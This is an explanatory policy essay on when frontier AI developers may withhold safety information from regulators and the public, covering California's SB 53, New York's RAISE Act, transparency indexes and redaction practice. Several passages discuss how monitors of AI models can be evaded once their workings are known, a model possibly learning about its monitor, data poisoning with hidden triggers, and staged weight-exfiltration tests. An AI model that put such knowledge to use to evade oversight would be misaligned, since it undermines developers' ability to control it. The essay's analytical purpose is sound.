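# Security as a reason for withholding information about AI from regulators and the public

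## What is being withheld, from whom, and for what stated reasons?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know more than anyone else about what their models can do, how the models behave in tests and how well their safeguards work. They publish some of this information, for instance in risk reports, which are developers' own assessments of their models' dangers and safeguards. They share some with governments or outside testers on condition of secrecy, and keep the rest inside the company. Developers mostly say they withhold information because publishing it would endanger security or give valuable knowledge to rivals.

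Until recently, AI companies could publish as much or as little as they liked. In May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary pledge to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Legislators have since made parts of that pledge mandatory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report when it releases a new one. If the company also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. New York and the European Union have similar rules, so what companies can withhold now depends largely on the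 exceptions to these requirements.

### Four audiences

A developer can withhold information from one audience while sharing it with another. Four audiences matter here: the public; regulators, meaning agencies that supervise developers or receive their reports; legislatures, which decide whether the rules are good enough; and outside evaluators, meaning organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its risk reports. Each would use the information differently and could leak it in different ways, so a decision to withhold it from one does not determine whether to withhold it from the others.

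The case for publication is that nobody knows in advance who will notice a problem. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology, and that policy should therefore often favour public disclosure. But published information also reaches competitors and criminals, which is why Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argued in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* for telling different audiences different things.

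Each of the narrower audiences has a weakness. Few people at a regulator would read the information, and the regulator can act on it, but citizens may be able to request its files. Legislators can change the law, but they do much of their work in public. An evaluator may have the most technical skill and the least power, since it depends on the company for access and may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such access can be extensive. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information such as how the companies use them. The public received METR's conclusions but only part of the evidence.

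Sometimes different audiences can be given different details about the same subject. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggested that a company could state publicly whether its data-centre security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its home government which of five security levels it has reached and what steps it has taken. California's legislators took a comparable approach. The public gets the report on each new model, the state's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of the risks from models in use inside the company, and the legislature is to get a yearly, anonymised account of serious incidents from 2027. According to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments had removed the assessments of internal use from what the public would receive.

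No general rule requires companies to give a narrower audience what they withhold from the public. Under the 2024 pledge, companies should share fuller detail with trusted actors such as home governments, but only "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that, if a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, the company would "aim to share" relevant information with the authorities, subject among other things to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". The graders gave that wording half marks because it was vague. Commercial reasons can therefore limit even private disclosure to government. In December 2026, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on Anthropic's behalf to give a UK parliamentary committee an unredacted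 METR report. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that a case against publication does not rule out disclosure to a committee in confidence.

### What developers hold back

Training methods and data are classic commercial secrets. Belfield notes that companies may have paid rights-holders for data, or built datasets that their rivals do not know exist. The amount of computing power used to train a model is also commercially sensitive, because competitors can use it to estimate costs, likely performance and perhaps a release date. Governments want the figure because many rules use it to trigger closer scrutiny. The security argument for secrecy is that naming the site of a training run invites cyberattack, but Belfield doubts this argument will last because the largest sites are becoming too conspicuous to hide.

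Results of capability tests are harder to classify. If a test finds that a model can break into computer networks, rivals learn how good the model is, and governments learn what to prepare for. Developers already publish many such results. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark scores for its Mythos model, including a leap in hacking ability, before releasing it. This makes it difficult to argue that such results can never be public, though the details of a particular test may still be sensitive.

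The security argument is most direct for safeguards. Charnock and colleagues distinguish these from alignment practices, though the two are often grouped under one heading. Alignment practices shape how a model tends to behave, and describing them will generally not reveal a specific weakness. Safeguards, such as monitoring systems or classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden), catch particular violations by a hostile user or by the model itself. If a developer publishes exactly how a monitor works, an attacker knows what to avoid. Disclosing incidents raises the same difficulty, because an account of how a model got past a control may also show others how to do it. Yet without such accounts, outsiders cannot tell how often controls fail or how badly.

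The last item is internal use, meaning a company's use of its own models for research, coding and testing, sometimes well before any customer sees them. Outsiders cannot experiment with an unreleased model as they can with a product on sale, so they depend almost entirely on what the developer tells them about it. Charnock and colleagues list the commercial concern that describing internal use would reveal how the company works. They also list the concern that admitting that models run for long stretches without human review "could attract public or regulatory scrutiny".

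That reason is reputational, and it recurs throughout their account, including for safeguards and internal governance. They think companies can manage most of the risks of disclosure by publishing high-level summaries and giving the detail to regulators and evaluators in confidence. Nobody has yet measured how much sensitive information these summaries reveal or how much they leave out. They concede that publishing a summary does not remove the risk that a regulator will read the full version and dislike it.

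### Redaction, confidential submission and public-records law

The simplest way to withhold information is to redact it, which means removing passages from a document before others see it, ideally leaving a visible mark where each passage stood. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, includes the line "[Appendix redacted]". A reader learns only that the appendix exists, which is enough to ask for it.

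Much of what developers withhold is not marked as redacted, because a company can summarize the details or leave them out of a report entirely. Counting redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer withholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of the same Anthropic report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, yet Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some unpublished material and had asked the company more than two dozen questions.

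Confidential submission means giving information to a public body on terms that keep it from the public. For example, large developers send quarterly summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know.

Such terms conflict with public-records (or freedom-of-information) law, which gives citizens a right to see documents that public bodies hold. According to the legislative summary of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 700* (2019), agencies in the state must make their records available for inspection unless the law exempts them. So by default, a reporter or a competitor can request a document that a company sends to an agency. California's legislators wrote an exemption that lets agencies refuse requests for developers' incident reports and assessments of internal use. The exemption only blocks requests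 from citizens, so officials may still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing the risks.

### Four grounds and one paragraph

Developers and legislators usually justify withholding information on one of four grounds, all of which California's redaction clause lists. Cybersecurity covers information that must be kept secret to protect the developer's systems, above all the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Public safety covers information that would help people who want to cause harm. National security covers information that would help a hostile state or expose a government's own work. Trade secrecy covers information that has economic value because rivals do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

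The grounds look distinct until one tries to apply them to a page. Take an invented paragraph from a risk report, on how a company filtered its training data:

> Before training, we used a list of topics from a government laboratory to remove documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter catches 94 per cent of such documents and does worst on scanned papers. We keep the removed material on a separate storage cluster. We also use the filter to grade ordinary web pages for quality, which cut our training costs by a fifth.

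The laboratory's list may be a matter of national security. The remark about scanned papers bears on public safety because it gives a clue to what the model may have learned despite the filter. The storage cluster is a cybersecurity matter because it holds a ready-made collection of dangerous documents. The trick with web pages is only a trade secret. The 94 per cent figure helps an attacker very little and a competitor not much more, but a regulator would need it to judge whether the filter works. Blacking it out would be a material redaction, meaning one that hides content that would change a conclusion of the document or is needed to check it.

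If the company removes the whole paragraph and gives "security" as the reason, that reason is true for most of the paragraph, but false for the web pages and very doubtful for the most important number. A reader outside the company cannot tell which parts it applies to.

### Whose interest the label protects

Withholding information for security reasons protects third parties, while withholding it for commercial reasons mainly protects the company. If a published detail helps someone build a weapon, the victims are people who had no say in the matter, and the company cannot take the detail back. Someone who distrusts the company entirely might still want it to keep that secret. Commercial secrecy also serves a public interest, which Cofone and Strandburg set out, because firms will invest less in new methods if competitors can copy them at once. But on their account this justifies secrecy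 only as far as the firm could not otherwise recover its investment, and trade-secret law has never given complete protection, because rivals may work the secret out for themselves. Delaying disclosure can also address some commercial concerns, though it does not help with a recipe for a pathogen. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators and auditors immediately how an internal model relates to those on sale, and telling the public a little later.

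The commercial and security reasons for withholding information also differ in strength when a regulator is the one asking. A regulator neither competes with the company nor wants to attack anyone, so both reasons reduce to the risk that the information will leak. How serious that risk is depends on whether the leaked information would help a rival or an attacker.

Commercial and security reasons for withholding information can overlap. White's letter described the missing passages as commercially sensitive and added that they could speed up other developers. If faster development everywhere makes everyone less safe, as many in the field believe, then keeping a trade secret also protects third parties. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that news of one company shifting its computing power towards automated research could push others to do the same. The argument is coherent, but it is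 very convenient for a company with a lead, and it would justify withholding nearly any useful discovery the company makes.

In practice, the company decides what counts as security-sensitive. Charnock and colleagues accept that, until the risks of disclosure are clearer, developers will decide what goes to the public and what goes elsewhere. The developer understands the material best, and an official may not recognise which detail would help an attacker. Cofone and Strandburg, however, treat those who build and run consequential AI systems as agents of the public, who act on its behalf but know more than it does and have interests of their own. They therefore argue that nobody should take claims of secrecy at face value or leave the choice to the party making them. They were writing mainly about systems that decide on things like loans and jobs, where the feared misuse is an applicant gaming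 the criteria. A leak about a frontier model could do more harm, which strengthens the case for withholding information from the public but does not make the company a more neutral judge of what to withhold.

### Sound, stretched or pretextual

A redaction labeled "security" can reflect any of three situations, and telling them apart is the main difficulty in what follows.

The security claim may be sound. The company in the example removes the remark about scanned papers and the location of the storage cluster, but it keeps the 94 per cent figure, states what kind of information it removed, and gives the regulator the full text.

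A company may have a valid security reason for withholding information but apply it too broadly. It may cut a whole page when only one sentence is dangerous, use a reason for keeping something from the public to keep it from a parliamentary committee, or keep withholding information long after the reason has lapsed. This can happen without bad faith, because removing a page is quicker for a cautious lawyer than arguing over a line, and nobody inside the company suffers if too much is cut.

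The stated reason may also be a pretext, not the real or main one. Suppose the filter catches 40 per cent, and the company hides the figure because it is embarrassing. None of the four grounds covers embarrassment, so the company has to cite a reason that they do cover. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholars Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal, who observed that companies learn to call embarrassing information a trade secret because the label can stall demands for disclosure. Belfield reports a similar allegation about AI, that openness about training data would reveal copied works and supply evidence for lawsuits.

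Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because others can later hold a published statement against them. This reasoning applies better to false statements than to omissions. Bommasani and colleagues give historical reasons for concern. Tobacco manufacturers in the 1950s paid for public statements stressing doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them, and ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly treated such forecasts as speculative. In their account, these companies spread doubt rather than citing security, so the cases are evidence that firms will hide bad news about their products, but not that AI developers use security to do it.

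## What harm can disclosure do?

A developer deciding whether to publish a fact cannot know who will read it, what those readers already know or what someone else will publish next year. The defender has to close every gap, because an attacker needs to find only one. A company can correct excessive secrecy by publishing later, but it cannot undo a disclosure. These points make the best general case for secrecy, under which a careful company should withhold information whenever it is in doubt.

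Almost no disclosure is certain to be harmless, so an argument for withholding information whenever there is doubt would apply to a company's electricity use as readily as to the settings of its monitoring system. The argument therefore has to be tested against particular kinds of information.

### Thieves and misusers

Disclosure can help someone steal a developer's model weights if it reveals which employees have access to them, how the internal network is laid out, or which known software flaws remain unpatched. Outsiders rarely need these details to judge whether the company is careful. A general description, such as a statement that two people must approve any access to the weights, is much less useful to a thief, who would have to assume a similar safeguard anyway.

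Developers' behaviour supports this distinction. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether the company makes a certain kind of information public. One indicator covers the measures that prevent theft of the weights, the subject on which companies might be expected to worry most about helping a thief. Eight companies disclosed enough to earn the point, including Google and Anthropic, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security.

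If a company has no system for catching disloyal employees, admitting this would embarrass it and also show a thief where to try. According to Bommasani and colleagues, outsiders can't tell whether leading developers have practices such as insider-threat detection and access controls. A developer might stay silent about them to avoid helping thieves or to avoid embarrassment. A regulator could get the answer in private without adding much to the danger.

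People who want to misuse a model would gain most from the contents of a dangerous-capability test. Wan and colleagues give credit for a reproducible risk evaluation only if the developer releases the code and prompts needed to repeat it, and IBM was the only developer to earn that point. IBM reported scores for harms such as deception, discrimination and leaks of personal information, and readers learn very little from a published prompt for those. They would learn more from a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because its questions show where amateurs get stuck and its marking scheme contains the right answers. A developer has a sound reason to publish the result and general method of such a test while showing the questions only to evaluators and governments.

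The harm from disclosing safeguards is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether and how they have stress-tested their monitors by having people try to get past them, because expert readers may spot weaknesses that the company missed. But an attacker could learn from the same account which attempts nearly worked. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, so developers evidently can publish the outline of a monitor. Publishing the details of a weakness is safer after the company has fixed it, although an attack that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's.

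Disclosure can also do harm without any attacker. Charnock and colleagues mention the worry that a company under pressure to publish facts about its internal governance will examine itself less closely, to avoid finding things it would have to reveal. Outsiders would never see this harm. This risk is a reason to show raw findings to an evaluator rather than to everyone, though a company that fears its regulator may be just as reluctant to examine itself.

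### What the companies told the Transparency Index

Companies seldom explain item by item why they withhold information, so their answers to the 2025 Index are unusually useful. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, though the team had rewritten many indicators and the set of companies had changed. Anthropic gave the same sentence for 27 indicators, calling the information proprietary and citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon said it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google said the same for 30, in some cases adding reasons specific to the subject.

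| What Google withheld information about | Reason it gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and their acquisition | Attackers could poison the data | Security |
| Computing power and model architecture | Trade secrets and reverse engineering | Mainly commercial, partly security |
| Total cost of development | Confidential business information | Commercial |
| Environmental impact | No standard way to report it | Practical |
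| Main distribution channels and downstream effects | Some aspects are hard to measure | Practical |

The practical reasons for publishing no energy or water figures are weak. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published theirs despite the lack of a common method for measuring them. Google trains its models on its own computers, so it should not have to ask a supplier for the energy and water readings.

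Data poisoning means planting material where a developer will collect it, so that the model learns something the attacker wants, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A poisoner would gain from knowing which websites a developer uses and how it filters them. But Google earned only four of the twelve points for data acquisition and none of the five for the properties of the data, which include their total size and mix of languages. Neither of those details seems likely to help a poisoner. The acquisition indicators also cover how companies pay data workers and the owners of licensed material, and there companies are probably more worried about bargaining power and lawsuits than about poisoning. Wan and colleagues cite copyright litigation as a reason developers disclose little about their data.

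The poisoning risk depends on how much the developer discloses. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes written descriptions of training data from access to the data themselves, which can mean yes-or-no answers about whether a particular document was included, a sample, or the whole dataset. A poisoner could use a yes-or-no service to confirm that a planted page had been included, but would have no use for a count of documents. The safer disclosures are also harder to check. Shen and colleagues explain that it is extremely difficult to verify a written description of training data with only the finished model.

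Secrecy about data can also weaken security. Bommasani and colleagues cite the possibility of data poisoning as one reason for transparency about how developers acquire data, since outsiders who know the sources can ask whether someone could tamper with them.

### Facts that combine

Google gave a version of the mosaic argument for withholding its computing figures. The argument is that facts that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive together. Google told the Index that exact numbers, combined with information such as the model's architecture and a summary of its training data, "could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach".

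The arithmetic behind this is real. A common rule of thumb for training a standard language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of computing operations, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Anyone who knows two of these can estimate the third. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens and training that took 6 × 10^23 operations. Dividing the second figure by six times the first gives a model of about 83 billion parameters, assuming that it went through the corpus once. In 2025 AI21 disclosed neither figure.

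A competitor would want that estimate, because a model's size affects what it costs to run, but it would not help anyone steal the weights. In its explanation, Google mentioned competitors first, then "bad actors", and described the security risk only as potential vulnerabilities found through reverse engineering. This concern has some merit, because an attacker who knew a model's design closely could build a stand-in and practise on it. But attackers can already practise on models whose weights anyone can download. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of fully transparent language models, researchers learned much of what they know about language models' vulnerabilities from such open-weight models, and applied it to closed ones as well.

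The equation also shows the limits of the mosaic argument. If a company publishes C but withholds D, readers can't use the equation to calculate N, so the argument justifies withholding only enough information to prevent such calculations. Google withheld nearly everything. It earned no points for basic information about the model and one out of nine for computing, which it got for saying whose computers it used.

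Google could reply that it does not control the other pieces. A supplier may mention D next year, a new law may require its disclosure, and anyone with a capable AI model can search the published record for it. This part of the mosaic argument is sound, but it also makes the argument very hard to refute, because any fact might be the missing piece for somebody. An outsider can assess the claim only if the company says what the other pieces are, what they would show together and who would use the result. Google named the pieces but was vague about how anyone would use the result.

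### Speeding up rivals

A company can keep a trade secret for commercial reasons, without a security argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, but notes that they make it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study the most advanced systems. White's letter about METR's report on Anthropic combined the commercial argument with the more ambitious claim that publishing a research method would speed up other developers and so endanger everyone.

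In the invented risk report, the company cut its training costs by a fifth by using a safety filter to grade web pages. If it publishes this trick, its rivals save money too and it loses a commercial advantage. To argue that publication would also harm safety, the company has to show that rivals were not about to find the trick themselves, in which case secrecy would gain only a few weeks. It also has to show that they would spend the savings on building more capable models sooner rather than cut prices. Even then, the public is worse off only if the earlier arrival of those models is dangerous, perhaps because the rivals have weaker safeguards or because governments have less time to prepare.

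The public benefit of secrecy also depends on how the leading company uses its lead. Using it to delay a release and finish safety tests, for example, protects the public. If the company instead uses it to train the next model, secrecy has helped the company stay ahead but done little for safety.

Outsiders can judge the company's motive by how it behaves elsewhere. If it would license the method to a rival at a good price, it is protecting income. A refusal to license proves less, since the lead may be worth more than any fee. A company that really feared acceleration would be as discreet about its methods with recruits and investors as it is in its safety reports. It would also be willing to share techniques that make models safer without making them more capable. Some techniques do both, such as a way of checking a model's reasoning that makes the model easier to supervise and better at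 its work. How to classify these depends on a forecast, and people acting in good faith may disagree about it.

IBM is only a limited counterexample to this secrecy, because it sells fairly small models to businesses that want assurance about what they are buying. It earned all 34 of the Index's points for information about how it built its model, and put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose least about computing for the models that probably used the most of it. Those models are also the most worth copying, for a competitor or a thief, so either competition or security could explain the pattern.

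Disclosure might also alarm rivals into moving faster, though Charnock and colleagues judge that danger minimal overall. They also see a risk that a developer will point to a competitor's weaker internal rules as proof that its own are good enough.

### Obscurity as a defence

Engineers use the term "security through obscurity", usually dismissively, for protecting a system by hiding how it works. Cryptographers have long preferred Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is much easier to change after a leak than a design is.

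Bommasani and colleagues make a similar objection about AI. In their view, general facts about risk can be public, obscurity will not work as a defence, and sensitive commercial information can go to the government.

This objection is convincing for general facts. If a company announces that its model is good at finding software flaws, criminals learn roughly what they would have learned by trying it. The objection is less convincing for safeguards, because current classifiers and monitors do not meet Kerckhoffs's standard. Many would perform worse against someone who had read their full specification, so keeping it secret provides some protection.

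How long obscurity protects a safeguard depends on whether attackers can experiment with it. Anyone can send a public model thousands of requests and learn which ones get past its filter. A monitor that watches a model inside the company is much harder to probe from outside, so obscurity should protect it for longer. The adversary may also be the model itself, which could learn about the monitor if a published description ended up in its training data.

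Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) attributes much of modern cryptography's strength to decades of open inquiry and independent review. It argues that confidence in a system should rest on the system's ability to withstand scrutiny, but it also supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems already in use.

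### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Such discoveries became public on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency announced that unnamed AI companies had reported some to the government. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

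They told the public in the statement that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They withheld their own methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact timing of the discoveries.

The security reason is strong here because each step from disclosure to harm is easy to follow. Attackers would learn where to look from the algorithm's name, and the method would save them much of the work. The weakness is in the mathematics, so there is no quick repair and users have to move to different algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI expect their own move to last into the first half of 2027. *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the National Security Agency's notice warning that adversaries are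 already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

Anthropic had also published some of its cryptographic research. Those findings, made with AI and released on 30 November, concerned the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. According to Goldwasser, the attack they described would need an astronomical amount of quantum computing to threaten systems now in use. Publishing an attack that nobody can carry out while withholding findings that might help a real attacker is what a company worried about harm would do. Neither company gains an obvious commercial advantage from withholding the methods, though both may benefit from appearing powerful and responsible.

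Partial disclosure did harm. While rumours were circulating, Schneier stressed in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that a result worth publishing is very different from one that breaks real communications. Outsiders could not tell which kind this was. The National Security Agency spoke of a significant threat, while the companies said that it was not immediate. Both statements can be true, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

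The lack of detail also made the official advice harder to assess. Schneier was surprised that the agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum algorithms, because these algorithms are all relatively new. An independent expert with that concern cannot weigh it against the older algorithms' weaknesses without knowing what they are. A newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group, which plans to review cryptographic results found by AI, might be able to make that comparison without publishing an attack.

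Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, considers responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond. She opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her point and suggests that secrecy can give users time to move to new standards but cannot replace the move. The companies set no date for publishing more. Once users have moved, the main remaining reason to withhold the methods will be that adversaries could use them to decrypt traffic they have already stored.

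## What do AI transparency laws allow companies to withhold?

California law requires a developer to publish a report on a model only once it makes the model available to others, so Anthropic and OpenAI did not have to publish one on the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses. Companies need no reason to withhold information that the law does not require them to publish, so the scope of a transparency law matters as much as the redactions it permits.

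California's AI transparency law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission was scheduled to gain the power to fine developers in August 2026. Several bills in the US Congress would add federal rules, but none is law.

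### What Californians can read

SB 53 requires large developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold, to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the level of ability at which a model could become dangerous, the protection of unreleased model weights from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its controls. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so general statements will probably satisfy the law.

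Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. The basic contents are harmless facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers also add summaries of their risk assessments, which must cover the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The word "summaries" gives these companies a lot of freedom. A company that leaves a bad test result out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it does not have to mark or explain the omission. The main constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An omission probably violates that ban only if it makes the rest of the summary misleading, and the ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

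The definition of catastrophic risk limits the reports further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company that has studied smaller harms, such as fraud against individual customers, can withhold the whole study.

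Under SB 53, the public gets no report on a model that the company uses only internally. The Office of Emergency Services does get confidential summaries, quarterly unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. The law's redaction clause covers only published documents, so it gives companies no right to black out passages in what they send to the office. But the law does not list what the summaries must contain, so a company that wants to keep something from the office can write a shorter summary.

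*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, includes a further exception. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. If a federal agency's contract forbade a developer to reveal certain test results, the developer could withhold them without using the redaction clause.

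### The redaction clause

When a company must publish information, it may remove passages on the usual grounds of trade secrecy, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It may also remove them to comply with another federal or state law, which could cover personal data or export-controlled technical information.

Two of these grounds are limited to "the frontier developer's" own trade secrets and cybersecurity, so a supplier's secret formula or an unpatched flaw in a customer's network does not obviously qualify. A company could try to justify withholding the customer's flaw on grounds of public safety. The clause does not cover the risk of a lawsuit, or business information that is sensitive but not a trade secret.

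A redaction must also be "necessary" to protect one of these interests, but SB 53 does not define the word. On a strict reading, a redaction is necessary only if no smaller one would give the same protection, so a company could not remove a whole page to hide one sentence. On a looser reading, the redaction only has to be sensibly connected to the interest. The strict reading fits the text better, because the legislature used "reasonable" and "as appropriate" elsewhere in the same section but chose a more demanding word here. Each company will apply the reading it prefers until a court decides the question.

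The company must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published document, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". So it can also cite security as a reason to say little about what it removed. It must keep the removed information for five years.

Companies often publish the required information inside a longer document, such as a system card, which describes a model and its tests. SB 53 allows this but is unclear about whether its redaction clause covers the whole document or only the parts that the law requires. If it covers only those parts, a company could black out anything in the rest of the document without having a reason the law permits or explaining the redaction.

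### A worked example

Suppose a large developer drafts this invented paragraph for a transparency report that it will publish in March 2026:

> A monitor checks the commands that the model runs on our network. In tests, it missed 18 of 120 staged attempts to copy the model weights. All 18 went through the backup service, which an engineer had reported as insecure eight months earlier. We cut the cost of the monitor by three-quarters by training it on old security logs. An outside firm staged the attempts.

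The company can remove the name of the backup service on cybersecurity grounds, at least until it has repaired the service. It can remove the training method if that qualifies as a trade secret. The 18 misses should stay, because a thief would assume that the monitor is imperfect anyway. The outside firm's role should also stay, because the report has to cover how outside evaluators were involved. The company will probably find the sentence about the engineer's warning hardest to publish, but the eight-month delay is of little use to a thief once the service's name is gone, and no permitted ground covers removing it.

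A careful company would publish this:

> A monitor checks the commands the model runs on our network. An outside firm tested it by staging 120 attempts to copy the model weights, and the monitor missed 18. All 18 went through [name of an internal system, removed to protect our cybersecurity until we have repaired it], which an engineer had reported as insecure eight months earlier. We cut the cost of the monitor by three-quarters by [training method, removed as a trade secret].

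Readers can see from each bracket what kind of information is missing and why. A less careful company might replace everything after the first sentence with "[Details of security tests removed: cybersecurity]". Cybersecurity is a permitted reason for withholding information, and the company could argue that a fuller notice would help an attacker. Readers would not learn that the monitor had failed 18 times or that the company had ignored a warning.

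In both cases the company has to keep the words it removed. SB 53 does not state when the five years begin, but if they run from publication, the company could delete the words in March 2031. It does not have to send them to anyone in the meantime. California's Attorney General could obtain them by using a general power to subpoena documents in an investigation, or after filing a lawsuit. A state lawyer who read them would see at once that the cybersecurity ground did not cover the engineer's warning.

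A company could avoid SB 53's redaction requirements by writing a vague summary instead. If its monitor caught 102 of 120 staged attempts to copy the model weights, the company could truthfully write, "The monitor caught most of the staged attempts to copy the model weights." It would not have to mark or justify the missing detail, and the redaction clause would not require it to keep the draft. SB 53 therefore makes an honest redaction more work for a company than a vague summary.

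### Who can challenge a redaction in California?

SB 53 does not assign anyone to review redactions. The Office of Emergency Services must review the serious incidents that developers report, but it need not review their frameworks or transparency reports. It also lacks general rulemaking power under the law, as Cooley points out, so it cannot set a standard for what a justification should contain.

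Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The law does not list improper redaction as a violation, so the Attorney General would have to argue either that a document with too much blacked out is not the "compliant document" the law requires, or that the company gave a false reason for a redaction and so made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The second argument gives the duty to justify redactions some force, because a company that gives a false reason takes a legal risk it would avoid by giving none.

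SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers. Frontier developers with less revenue may also use the redaction clause, but the law provides no civil penalty if they abuse it.

The Attorney General would also need a reason to investigate, and the redaction may hide the evidence. That evidence would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain staff for reporting that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. This protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The engineer in the example might qualify, but these provisions do not cover a disclosure to a journalist.

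Citizens cannot get the text that companies withhold by requesting it from the state, because the state does not have it. The documents the state does have are entirely exempt from public-records requests, even harmless pages. California's constitution requires legislators to explain such a limit on public access. They said the documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident, and did not mention trade secrets.

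### New York's version

New York's redaction clause is almost a copy of California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows "necessary" redactions on the same grounds, and it also requires companies to describe and justify them and to keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither law names a reviewer for the redactions.

New York's law differs from California's mostly in what the regulator can do. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive developers' confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and developers need the office's agreement to send them less often than every three months. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, which California's law does not expressly allow. California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before they pass on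 an incident report, while New York's may consider them if they choose.

New York's office can also make rules, including ones that require developers to publish more or to send it their frameworks. It could use this power to ask for unredacted frameworks, though a developer might object that the law expressly allows redactions. If the office succeeded, a state official could routinely compare the published text with the original. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

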